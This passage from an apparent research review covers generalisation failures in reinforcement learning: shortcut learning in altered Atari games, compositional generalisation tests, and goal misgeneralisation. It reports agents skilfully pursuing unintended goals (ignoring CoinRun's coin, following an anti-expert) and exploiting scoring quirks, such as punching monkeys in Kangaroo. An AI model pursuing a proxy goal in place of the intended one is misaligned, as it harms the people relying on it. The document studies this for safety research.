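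It is unclear why IMPALA held up better. In one place, the researchers point to its network, which is more complex than the standard one they say all the other algorithms used. In another, they point to how it collects data and updates its policy. But the appendix says that the PPO agents also used an IMPALA-style network. If so, the network alone can't explain the difference, because PPO did much worse.

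### Agents that receive objects

An *object-centred* agent receives information about the objects on the screen, such as their types and positions, instead of the raw image. This removes irrelevant detail, so it might remove some shortcuts too. Delfosse and colleagues tested several designs. Some receive simplified images that show only the objects, and one of these designs puts each type of object in its own layer. Another receives a list of numbers describing the objects. SCoBots, a further design, choose actions with decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests that a person can read.

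These agents coped well with colour changes. With the red paddle and ball in Breakout, the agent that receives layered images scored 390, compared with 371 in the original game. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river. New colours cut the score of the ordinary PPO agents in this game from 16,186 to 368, while the layered-image agent stayed at about 8,000.

Changes to how the game works were much harder for the object-centred agents. None of them scored more than 75 points in Frostbite with stationary ice, and none scored anything in Seaquest, a submarine game, after the researchers removed the enemies. In Pong, the results depended on the agent's design. With the lazy enemy, the layered-image agent scored 17, down from 19, and SCoBots scored 17, up from 16. The agent that receives a list of numbers fell from 19 to −20, the worst result of any agent in the study. Its list includes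 the opponent's exact position, which may make the shortcut even easier to learn.

SCoBots had the smallest overall decline, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But they were also weaker on the original games, scoring 21 in Breakout, where PPO scored 391, and zero in Kangaroo. The performance change has the same weakness as the generalisation gap, since it can be small just because an agent learned little in the first place.

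Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* that part of the problem is how agents receive positions. Most object-centred agents receive each object's position on the screen. In Asterix, where the player collects objects such as cauldrons, the coordinates of a cauldron five pixels to the player's right therefore change with the player's location, and the agent has to learn the same response many times. The researchers instead subtract the player's position from each object's position, so a cauldron five pixels to the right always has the same coordinates.

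Researchers trained agents on the original versions of 10 games and tested them on one HackAtari variation of each. Given screen positions as input, an agent built on a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) lost 30% of its performance, and one with a simpler network lost 62%. With relative positions, the losses were 4% and 7%.

However, an ordinary pixel agent also lost only 7% in this test, which seems to contradict the collapses reported in 2025. The two studies used mostly different variations, and only the one for Frostbite had also been in the human study. The Pong variation deletes the opponent from the list of objects, which hides it only from object-centred agents, according to the 2025 study's documentation. The 2026 study also averages only the middle half of the results, so a few complete collapses may not affect the average. A single algorithm can also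 respond very differently to different changes. In the 2025 study, PPO's score in the maze game Amidar rose from 1,052 to 1,313 when all the enemies became pigs, but its score in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 7,225 to 326 in one of the new mazes. The 2026 set includes both kinds of change. An average drop therefore depends as much on the choice of variations as on the agents.

Another test in the 2026 study shifted the whole scene on the screen without rearranging the objects. The pixel agent lost 88% of its performance, while the agents given relative positions lost at most 5%. Shifting the scene doesn't change the input these agents receive, so their result follows almost directly from the design. The benefit depends on choosing a suitable reference point. In a simple game of tag, the transformer agent made about 22 catches per episode when it received positions relative to the player, but 1.4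 when they were relative to a fixed landmark.

### From a lower score to flawed reasoning

Delfosse and colleagues argue that because their variations make the games easier, the drops in score "reveal flawed reasoning rather than increased task difficulty". The paper's title uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task. Even so, there are several objections to inferring flawed reasoning from a lower score.

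Nothing in training discouraged the agents from using the shortcuts. In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle is a reliable guide to the ball's height, so a policy that relies on it loses little or no reward. Similarly, the robot zookeeper described by Ghosh and colleagues gained nothing in training by looking through the windows. On this view, the Pong agent found a good solution to the problem it was given, and the mistake was training it on only one version of the game.

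Training agents on the changed games supports this view. In the 2024 study, PPO agents trained on the original Pong scored −12.6 against the lazy enemy, but agents trained against the lazy enemy from the start scored 18.1. Agents trained on the original Ms. Pac-Man scored 456 in a new maze, while agents trained in that maze scored 2,228. The algorithm and network could therefore learn to play the changed games, so the original agents failed because of what they had learned.

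Retraining did not always help. In Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, and in Donkey Kong without barrels, agents scored zero even when they had trained on the simplified version. People averaged 12,200 and 50,000 in the same games. Random play also scores zero in both, so the agents probably never found a reward to learn from. This failure of exploration would explain their scores even if they had not learned a shortcut.

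Some of the simplifications also remove the agent's main source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must rescue her joey, but the game also awards points for punching monkeys. The 2024 study found that punching monkeys led to scores 4.5 times higher than pursuing the goal described in the manual, so punching was the better strategy for an agent trained to maximise its score. Once the monkeys are removed, the agent needs a different strategy, which it had little reason to learn in the original game. Its score of zero shows that it had not learned to rescue the joey, but does not show that it had learned the wrong way to earn points in the original game.

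People had several advantages in the comparison. They brought outside knowledge to the games, and before playing they read a page explaining the objective, the scoring and the controls. Their test was also adaptive, because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, whereas the agents' networks stayed fixed, making their test zero-shot. All the people played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. A control group that played the original game twice would have shown how much.

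The percentages can also exaggerate how well people did. In Boxing, people scored −2.8 in the original game, below the random player's 1.5. They improved to −0.9 in the changed version, which was still below random but counts as a gain of about 50%. The PPO agents fell from 99 to −1, about the same as people's score. In the Asterix variation, the random player's score rose from 219 to 2,063, so much of people's large gain may reflect more generous scoring. The smaller improvements are also uncertain because only about eight people played each game. In Breakout, the 95% confidence interval for people's score was 3 to 14 before the change and 4 to 19 after it.

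These objections weaken the comparison with people more than they weaken the evidence about the agents. Practice and prior knowledge may partly explain why people improved, but they don't explain why recolouring a paddle and ball cut PPO's Breakout score by 99%. The recolouring removed no source of points and didn't change the best way to play, so the agents' skill depended on colours irrelevant to the task. Whether that counts as flawed reasoning depends partly on what we mean by reasoning, but it shows that a high score in one game can come from a policy that works only under narrow conditions.

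Later results agree, although they come from a team that overlaps with the original one. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules, for example to move a ladder or turn a bonus into a penalty. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on modified versions. Performance fell in most cases, and on several games, replacing the images of objects without changing the gameplay was enough to break pixel agents. The researchers also note that small differences in implementation disrupt agents moved between the original and rebuilt games.

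Delfosse and colleagues now acknowledge that some modifications change a game's objective, difficulty or best strategy, which makes a drop in score ambiguous. They recommend reporting separate results for changes to appearance, game dynamics and rewards, and for simplifications and harder variations. By that standard, the recoloured Breakout paddle and the missing Kangaroo monkeys belong in different categories, though the 2025 study counted both as evidence of the same failure.

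## Tests on new combinations of known parts

A compositional test gives an agent a new combination of parts it already knows. For example, an agent that has practised picking up pigs and walking to sheep might be told to pick up a sheep. This differs from the test in which researchers turned Breakout's paddle red, which showed the agent something it had never seen.

Combinations quickly outnumber parts. Ten verbs and 100 nouns make 1,000 instructions, but an agent that learns what each word contributes has only 110 words to learn and doesn't have to practise every instruction.

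### Five forms of compositional generalisation

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) separates five abilities that researchers had been testing under one name. The paper is about language, but Kirk and colleagues applied its list to reinforcement learning and illustrated part of it with an agent that stacks blocks.

- *Systematicity* is the ability to recombine known parts and rules. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Similarly, an agent that has mastered the basics of stacking should be able to build arrangements it has never built before.
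- *Productivity* is the ability to go beyond the length or size seen in training. An agent that has built towers of up to four blocks might have to build one of seven.
- *Substitutivity* is the ability to cope when an equivalent part replaces a familiar one. Blocks of a new colour should stack in the same way as the old ones.
- *Localism* concerns whether a system works out the meaning of each part separately before combining them. In 14 − (2 + 3), we can replace the bracket with 5 and get the same answer.
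- *Overgeneralisation* is the tendency to apply a rule even to its exceptions, as when a child says "goed" instead of "went".

Substitutivity means slightly different things in the two papers. Hupkes and colleagues train a model on both synonyms, then check whether swapping them changes its output. In their harder version, one synonym appears only in very short sentences, so the model can't learn the equivalence from the surrounding words. In the other paper, the agent is given a block in a colour it has never seen and has to treat the colour as irrelevant. That is reasonable after training with blocks of many colours, but not after training only with red ones.

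Localism, or interpreting a phrase independently of the sentence around it, isn't always desirable, since the meaning of a phrase in ordinary language often depends on that sentence. Overgeneralisation is an error that can show learning, because a child who says "goed" has probably learned a rule. Hupkes and colleagues therefore put exceptions in the training data and check whether the model first applies the general rule to them.

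They also point out that any model that copes with new inputs must be recombining something. They think the interesting question is whether the model's parts and rules match those that generate the data. An agent in Pong that tracks the opponent's paddle can handle many new positions of the paddles and ball, but its rule fails when the opponent stands still.

### Building a fair split

Suppose an agent receives instructions made of one verb and one object. The researchers could divide the nine possible instructions as follows.

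| | Pig | Sheep | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | Training | Training | Test |
| Pick up | Training | Test | Training |
| Transform | Test | Training | Training |

Every verb and every object appears twice in training, but the agent never practises the three test instructions. If it fails to pick up the sheep, that can't be because it has never seen a sheep or never learned to pick anything up.

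The split would be much weaker if the researchers also withheld "pick up the pig". The pig would then appear only with "visit" during training, so an agent could earn full reward on pig instructions by walking to the pig and ignoring the verb, a shortcut like the one in Pong. Each room also needs more than one kind of object, or the agent could ignore the noun.

The right response to a test instruction must also follow from the training tasks. Hupkes and colleagues require a test combination to be plausible given the rest of the data. Suppose "transform" turned most animals into ice but pigs into gold. An agent that had never transformed a pig in training could not be expected to know this.

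Random seeds alone don't give researchers this kind of control. With language models, it is hard to confirm that a test combination is new, because the training text may already contain it.

### Early tests with written commands

Many early compositional tests involved no reward. In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a network translates a written command such as "jump around right" into a sequence of actions. According to Hupkes and colleagues, the networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample, but did very badly when the commands required longer action sequences or used a word the networks had learned only in isolation.

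Another test from 2018 used lookup tables, which pair each input with an output. If one table turns 00 into 10 and another turns 10 into 01, applying them in order turns 00 into 01. The researchers trained many networks from different random starting points, and only a very small fraction learned to combine the tables. This suggests that a network may be able to represent a compositional solution even if training seldom finds it, so one network's failure is weak evidence about what its design can do.

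Ruis and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of test in a grid world called gSCAN. A network receives the grid and a command such as "walk to the red square", and produces a sequence of moves. Particular combinations, such as red squares as targets, are withheld from training and used in the tests. The baseline networks did well on a random sample of commands but failed on several of the withheld combinations. They had learned by imitating correct sequences, so their failures are evidence about networks and training data rather than about learning from reward.

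### Verbs and objects learned from reward

*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh et al., 2017) trained agents on combinations of verbs and objects in a 3D world built with Minecraft. The world had seven kinds of object, including pigs, sheep and boxes, and its layout changed in every episode. The agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel image and had to visit, pick up or transform a given object, and recognise when it had finished.

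With ordinary training, the agent succeeded in 99.8% of episodes on training instructions but only 34.8% on unseen combinations. An agent that found the right object and then picked one of the three verbs at random would succeed about a third of the time, but the overall score can't show whether this happened.

The researchers then added a training objective based on analogies. The network represents each instruction as a list of numbers, or vector. If e stands for this vector, the objective pushes the network towards

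e(pick up, sheep) − e(pick up, pig) ≈ e(visit, sheep) − e(visit, pig)

Changing "pig" to "sheep" should change the vector in the same way whatever the verb. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "visit pig" is (1, 1), "visit sheep" is (4, 1) and "pick up pig" is (1, 3). The vector for "pick up sheep" should then be (4, 3), even though the agent has never practised that instruction. The network could satisfy the formula by giving every instruction the same vector, so two further penalties keep different instructions apart and prevent false analogies.

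Oh and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of unseen task. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Unseen task | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of verb and object | 34.8 | 99.5 |
| "Interact with" applied to new objects | 2.2 | 99.7 |
| New numbers of repetitions | 24.9 | 94.5 |

Agents succeeded on at least 97.5% of training episodes in every case, with or without analogies, so the difference did not show up in their training scores.

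The improvement depends on knowledge that the researchers supplied. They told the network which instructions formed analogies, and therefore that verbs and objects vary independently. For example, in the "interact with" test, the correct response was to pick up some kinds of object and transform others, and the agent could not work out from its training which response a new object required. The researchers provided this information by allowing analogies only within each group. The 99.7% score therefore shows only that the agent could use the grouping it was given.

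In the repetition test, the agent practised doing a task one, three or five times and then had to do it two, four, six or seven times. Two and four lie between the practised numbers, and six and seven lie beyond them, so the test covers both interpolation and productivity. The analogies in this test encoded arithmetic, for instance that going from two to five is like going from three to six.

### Longer lists of instructions

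Oh and colleagues tested productivity more directly with lists of instructions. They trained the agent's basic skills, then froze them. A second network, the controller, learned to read a list and choose which skill to use. It kept a pointer to the current instruction. At each update, it could leave the pointer in place or move it one instruction in either direction. Some instructions, such as "pick up 3 pigs", required it to repeat a skill and keep count.

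The agent received a reward for completing the whole list but none for completing individual instructions, and it lost 0.1 at every step. Boxes also appeared at random and gave a bonus when transformed, so the agent could sometimes gain by interrupting its current task.

After training on lists of four instructions, the agent completed 95% of such lists, 75% of lists of 20 familiar instructions, and 56% of lists of 20 that included unseen ones. A rough calculation suggests that the drop from 95% to 75% came mostly from longer lists providing more opportunities for mistakes. If each instruction succeeds independently with the same probability, a 95% success rate on lists of four implies about 98.7% on each instruction. At that rate, the agent would complete 77% of lists of 20, close to the 75% observed.

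The agent failed roughly twice as often per instruction on unseen instructions as on familiar ones, since a success rate of 56% over 20 unseen instructions implies about 97.1% on each. These estimates also fit the average progress that Oh and colleagues report. With a constant failure rate, the agent would complete about 17 familiar or 15 unseen instructions before its first mistake, and the reported averages were 18 and 14.

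Success depended heavily on the design of the controller. An agent that chose every movement directly, without the separate skills, completed only 1% of lists even in training. Another version, which could switch skills only after finishing the current one, completed 31% of the training lists and none of the lists of 20. If it succeeded on 31% of lists of four, accumulated mistakes alone would reduce its success on lists of 20 to about 0.3%, so its score of zero doesn't show any special difficulty with long lists.

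### More variety instead of built-in analogies

*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) examines which features of an environment help an agent combine words without a special training objective. The agent, built from standard network components, could follow new instructions without further training. Hill and colleagues identified three influences on this ability: the number of objects and words the agent encountered in training, its viewpoint, and the variety of images it saw as it moved.

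A first-person view may help because an object looks much the same once the agent has turned to face it, wherever it lies in the room. The agent can then reuse one way of picking things up. In a fixed view from above, the same object can appear anywhere in the image. Atari agents benefited similarly when researchers gave them object positions relative to the player.

The researchers suggest that strong generalisation may emerge in a rich environment rather than a simple, abstract one. If so, some failures in simple grid worlds may come from a lack of variety in training rather than a general inability to combine known parts. But the researchers emphasise that their agent "in no way exhibits complete systematicity" and does not match the full range expected of an adult human.

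Combining known parts is harder in robotics because the parts affect each other physically. CompoSuite (Mendez and colleagues, 2022) combines four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four goals into 256 tasks. Researchers can train an agent on some of these tasks and test it on the rest. An arm that has moved a box to a shelf and pushed a plate around a wall has met all the parts of the task "move a plate to a shelf". But a plate needs a different grip from a box, so the agent can't just replay the movements it used for the box. CompoSuite found that existing methods had shortcomings when tested on unseen combinations.

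### Combining tasks by formula

Researchers can also combine skills with a formula whose result they can prove correct, as Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) did in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that has learned to collect blue objects and to collect square ones can use their method to collect blue squares with no further training.

The researchers train an *extended value function*, Q(s, g, a), which gives the return from taking action a in state s and then heading for a particular final state g, such as holding the blue square. A large penalty for ending anywhere else makes the agent learn a route to each final state, including ones that the current task does not reward. An ordinary value function would not be enough because it estimates only the best return available in the current task. If an agent has learned to collect blue objects, that estimate may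 reflect only a nearby blue circle, and it contains no separate information about a blue square further away.

For two tasks A and B, the formulas are

- A AND B: Q(s, g, a) = min[Q_A(s, g, a), Q_B(s, g, a)]
- A OR B: Q(s, g, a) = max[Q_A(s, g, a), Q_B(s, g, a)]
- NOT A: Q(s, g, a) = Q_all(s, g, a) + Q_none(s, g, a) − Q_A(s, g, a)

Q_all belongs to a task in which every final state is desirable, and Q_none belongs to a task in which no final state is desirable. To act, the agent chooses the final state and action with the highest combined value.

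Suppose an agent is in a room with four objects. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, picking up a desired object gives 1, and picking up any other object gives 0. The episode ends when the agent picks up an object. The blue circle is two steps away, so its value is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the "blue" task and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 in the "square" task. The table gives the values when the agent takes the best first step towards each object.

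| Object | Steps away | Blue | Square | Blue AND square | Blue OR square | NOT blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Blue square | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Red square | 3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red circle | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

For "blue AND square", the blue square has the highest value, 0.6, so the agent fetches it even though it is the furthest object. For "blue OR square", the agent fetches the nearest suitable object, the blue circle. For "NOT blue", the red circle has the highest value, 0.9 + (−0.1) − (−0.1) = 0.9, so the agent fetches it. The formulas also work in sequence. For "square AND NOT blue", taking the minimum of the "square" and "NOT blue" columns gives the red square the highest value, 0.7.

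The method works because the route to a given object is the same in every task. Only the reward at the end differs, and taking the minimum or maximum selects the right reward. From two basic tasks, an agent can build 16, one for every possible set of desirable objects in this room.

This requires strong assumptions. All tasks must share the same physics and final states and differ only in the reward at the end, and each final state must be either desirable or undesirable. The formulas can't express "pick up the pig, then the sheep", because the episode ends when the agent picks up the first object. They also can't express that a blue square is good but a blue circle is slightly better.

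The environment must also be deterministic, so that each action always has the same result. Suppose the floor is slippery and two acceptable objects lie side by side. The best plan may be to head between them and take whichever one the agent slides into. The extended value function treats reaching one object as a failure when the agent was heading for the other, so it undervalues this plan.

Learned values are also only estimates. An overestimate in either task can lead the agent to choose an unsuitable object under OR, and an underestimate in either can make it miss the right object under AND. Because the researchers supply the rule for combining tasks, even perfect results provide little evidence about whether an agent would find such a rule through ordinary training.

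### New goals for world models

Agents that plan with a world model need to recombine states and actions. To reach a new goal, an agent may have to predict the result of a familiar action in a familiar place where it has never seen anyone take that action. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in models that learn from recordings of expert behaviour, without reward, and then have to plan for goals the experts were not pursuing.

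In one of the original tasks, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. An expert far from the block usually moves towards it. In a new task, Avoid-T, the agent must move to a corner without touching the block. The positions and movements are all familiar, but the agent now has to move away from the block in places where the experts approached it.

A model can score perfectly on the recordings without learning what actions do. For example, if the recorded expert always moves one step right along a line, a model that ignores the action and predicts "position + 1" makes no mistakes in training. If a planner then uses the model to predict the result of a step left from position 5, it gets 6 instead of 4. Nam and colleagues prove that if actions sometimes have different effects, no model that ignores them can be correct across all the new combinations.

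AnyGoal has four original tasks and eight variants. Four variants need only movement through free space, such as following a new route or moving around an object. The other four require contact, such as pulling a peg out after learning to insert it. For each variant, the researchers checked that individual quantities, such as the agent's position, the block's angle and the action, stayed within the range of the original recordings and took values that were common in them. They then checked how rarely the full combinations of these values had occurred in the recordings.

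The table shows the percentage of planning attempts that succeeded on the original task and on the variant. LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model learn from images. The model in the last column receives the true positions and angles, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image.

| Original task → variant | Contact needed | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | Model given true state |
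|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross two rooms → follow a new route | No | 89 → 81 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Push block → avoid it | No | 85 → 27 | 85 → 85 | 93 → 100 |
| Insert peg → move around the target box | No | 27 → 28 | 70 → 74 | 74 → 92 |
| Move cube → move only the arm | No | 31 → 7 | 73 → 75 | 30 → 95 |
| Push block → turn it the opposite way at the target | Yes | 85 → 46 | 85 → 32 | 93 → 71 |
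| Push block to target → push it away | Yes | 85 → 57 | 85 → 51 | 93 → 81 |
| Insert peg → extract it | Yes | 27 → 6 | 70 → 24 | 74 → 17 |
| Move cube → move it with a diagonal grip | Yes | 31 → 27 | 73 → 52 | 30 → 19 |

The model given the true state did at least as well on all four free-space variants and worse on all four that required contact. Two other models given the true state showed the same pattern, so problems with recognising images can't explain all the failures.

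Nam and colleagues offer an explanation based on which quantities affect each other. When an agent moves through empty space, its next position depends on its current position and its action. A distant block doesn't affect this, so a new arrangement of block and agent doesn't require a new kind of prediction. When the agent pushes the block, the result depends on the block's angle, the point of contact and the direction of the push. The training data may include each of these values but not their combination.

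Working from images caused further problems. LeWorldModel's success fell from 85% to 27% on Avoid-T, while a model with the same type of predictor but access to the true state reached 100%. The Sensorimotor World Model, which uses a similar network to LeWorldModel, stayed at 85%. It also learns to infer which action took place between two images, which encourages it to represent the effects of actions. This may have helped in free space, although the two image models differ in other ways. The extra training did not prevent large losses in the contact tasks.

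The researchers also looked for models that partly ignored actions. They kept the state the same, replaced the recorded action with others from a fixed set, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. It changed less in regions where the experts' goal strongly constrained their behaviour. This is consistent with the model having learned to predict what an expert would do, but a small change in the representation doesn't by itself mean that the prediction was wrong.

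### How much of the loss comes from recombination

The drops in AnyGoal are ambiguous in the same way as those in altered Atari games, because the variants also differ in difficulty. Success with the true state rose from 30% to 95% when the robot no longer had to move the cube, which suggests that the new task was easier to plan. Some of the contact tasks may be harder than the originals for similar reasons. Training a model directly on recordings of each variant would help separate difficulty from failure to recombine.

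The models' prediction errors provide some independent evidence. For the model in the last column of the table, the error over five steps rose by a factor of 476 when the block had to face the opposite way, but only by a factor of 1.2 on Avoid-T. Such ratios can exaggerate the problem when the original error is tiny. The same model's error rose by a factor of 940 with the diagonal grip, but from only 0.000056. Another model given the true state started with an error of 0.052 on the cube task, and its error fell with the new grip.

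Planning success can also rise when predictions get worse. When the robot only had to move its arm, the prediction error of the model in the last column rose 14-fold, yet its planning success more than tripled. A planner needs to find only one sequence of actions that works, and there are usually many when the arm moves through free space, while contact tasks leave less room for error.

A plan in AnyGoal also has to achieve fairly little to succeed. The planner has 50 steps to reach a state from 25 steps later in a recording of the variant. In the extraction task, this may be only part of removing the peg and putting it down.

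The diagonal grip may test more than recombination. Each position and angle appears in the original recordings, but the gripper now holds the cube by opposite edges instead of parallel faces, which Nam and colleagues call a novel contact regime. A model may therefore fail because it has not learned this kind of contact, rather than because it cannot combine what it has learned.

### Which forms agents pass

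Systematicity has been tested more thoroughly in agents than the other four forms. Agents succeed most often when the parts work independently and the agent has either varied training or built-in knowledge of how the parts combine. In the Minecraft tasks, the verb and the object worked independently, but the agent still needed the analogies to do well. Objects that touch no longer work independently, and even a model given the true state then performs much worse.

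Productivity depends on whether an agent can keep going past the length it practised and on how reliably it completes each step. The Minecraft agent could follow much longer lists of instructions than it had practised, but an agent that succeeds on 98.7% of instructions would complete only about 27% of lists of 100. A test with longer lists should therefore report how far the agent gets as well as how often it finishes.

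There is much less evidence from agents about the other three forms. The recoloured Atari games test part of substitutivity, and ordinary pixel-based agents trained with one set of colours often failed them. To match the original definition more closely, Kirk and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent can use an equivalent word, object or tool. For localism, they propose giving an agent two commands separately and then together to see whether its interpretation changes.

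One proposed way to test for overgeneralisation is to see how an agent responds to exceptions in its instructions or in the rules of the environment. Suppose an agent can lift every block in its training rooms except one that is glued down. It should learn to leave that block alone but still try to lift new ones. If it keeps pulling at the glued block, it has probably learned a general rule about blocks. If it ignores every new block, it may have learned only which particular blocks it can lift.

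## When an agent skilfully pursues the wrong goal

A low score in a new environment can reflect two failures. The agent may lose its skill and, for example, get stuck or walk into enemies. Or it may keep its skill but use it to pursue something other than the intended goal, a failure researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

An agent that has lost its skill can cause accidents, but a skilful agent with the wrong goal can do much worse than one that acts at random. The usual remedies may also make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a world model and a separate, learned model of the reward. Improving the world model would normally make the agent more competent in new environments, but if the reward model is biased, it would also make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

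### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the platform game described earlier, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the end and fetching the coin earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

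An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the trained agent may have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points by avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and also made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it was probably collecting coins by accident.

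Slightly varying the coin's position during training largely solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and doing so in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to fetch coins from anywhere in a level.

The original agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better. However, PPO also trains a *critic*, the part of the network that estimates the value of each state, and the critic gave the highest value to states just before the wall. Its estimates did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The critic and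 the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

The substitute goal can also be a useful step towards the real one. In another game from the same paper, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

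### A definition based on behaviour

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without assuming that an agent's network represents a goal. In their terms, a model is *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is *consistent* with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test environment, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

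In one example, an agent in a 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for a wrong one. During training, a computer-controlled partner often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and did far worse than a random policy. It kept following even though its observations included the negative rewards.

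When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. It had lost its skill, because it no longer did anything coherent.

The agent could learn the wrong goal even though the reward for visiting spheres was correct throughout training, because following the partner in the training environments always meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

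The definition excludes some failures caused by shortcuts. The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle don't clearly qualify, because they mostly missed the ball once that paddle froze, and it is hard to name another goal they were pursuing well. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

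### Predicting what an agent will pursue

In these experiments, researchers learned what an agent was pursuing only by testing it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goal from its training.

Their agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 cells, with a new maze in every episode. Reaching the goal object earned a reward of 1, and each step that didn't reach it brought a penalty of 0.1. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, coloured black, red or blue. The researchers trained one agent on each of these 12 objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different black or red object. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

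Each test maze contained two objects. The researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent for 100 episodes on every pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training specified how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. If V_A and V_B are the scores of objects A and B, then

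P(A reached before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object that scores 200 points more than another should therefore win about 76% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. On average, 89.7% of these predictions were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. This average excludes near-ties and covers 298 agents, including 190 from a further experiment that added distracting objects to the training mazes.

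Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest influence.

Agents also kept their preferences for earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage of training no longer rewarded it for reaching either. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross.

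### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

1. Describe each object with a list φ of ten features, four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and a 0 for everything else.
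2. Let ten adjustable numbers, w, stand for what the agent has learned. A matrix S converts them into a value for each feature. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, which is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
3. Convert values into choices. The predicted probability that the agent reaches A rather than B or neither is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 represents reaching neither.
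4. Simulate training on a goal. Start all ten numbers at the same value, w₀, and change them in 100 steps to increase p + τh(p). Here p is the predicted probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This second term is largest at p = 0.5, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
5. If the agent had a second goal, repeat the simulation for that goal, starting from the numbers that the previous stage produced.
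6. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and w₀ to reduce the error. All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted numbers.

If there is no distracting object, training in the simulation moves the value of the goal towards 1/τ. The order of goals can matter. For example, suppose τ = 1, all values start at zero, and S treats every feature equally. Training then raises the values of the goal's colour and shape by equal amounts until they add up to 1.

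| Training goals | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Training on a red cross doesn't remove the values learned from earlier training on a blue diamond. If the agent trains first on a red diamond instead, "red" already contributes 0.5 to the value of a red cross, so only 0.5 remains to be learned. Half of that, 0.25, goes to "cross".

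With the fitted matrix S, some features can gain value faster than others. When values start at zero, training on a red cross gives "cross" about 67% of the value gained, while training on a red diamond gives "diamond" only 44%. This matches the difference between the two real agents.

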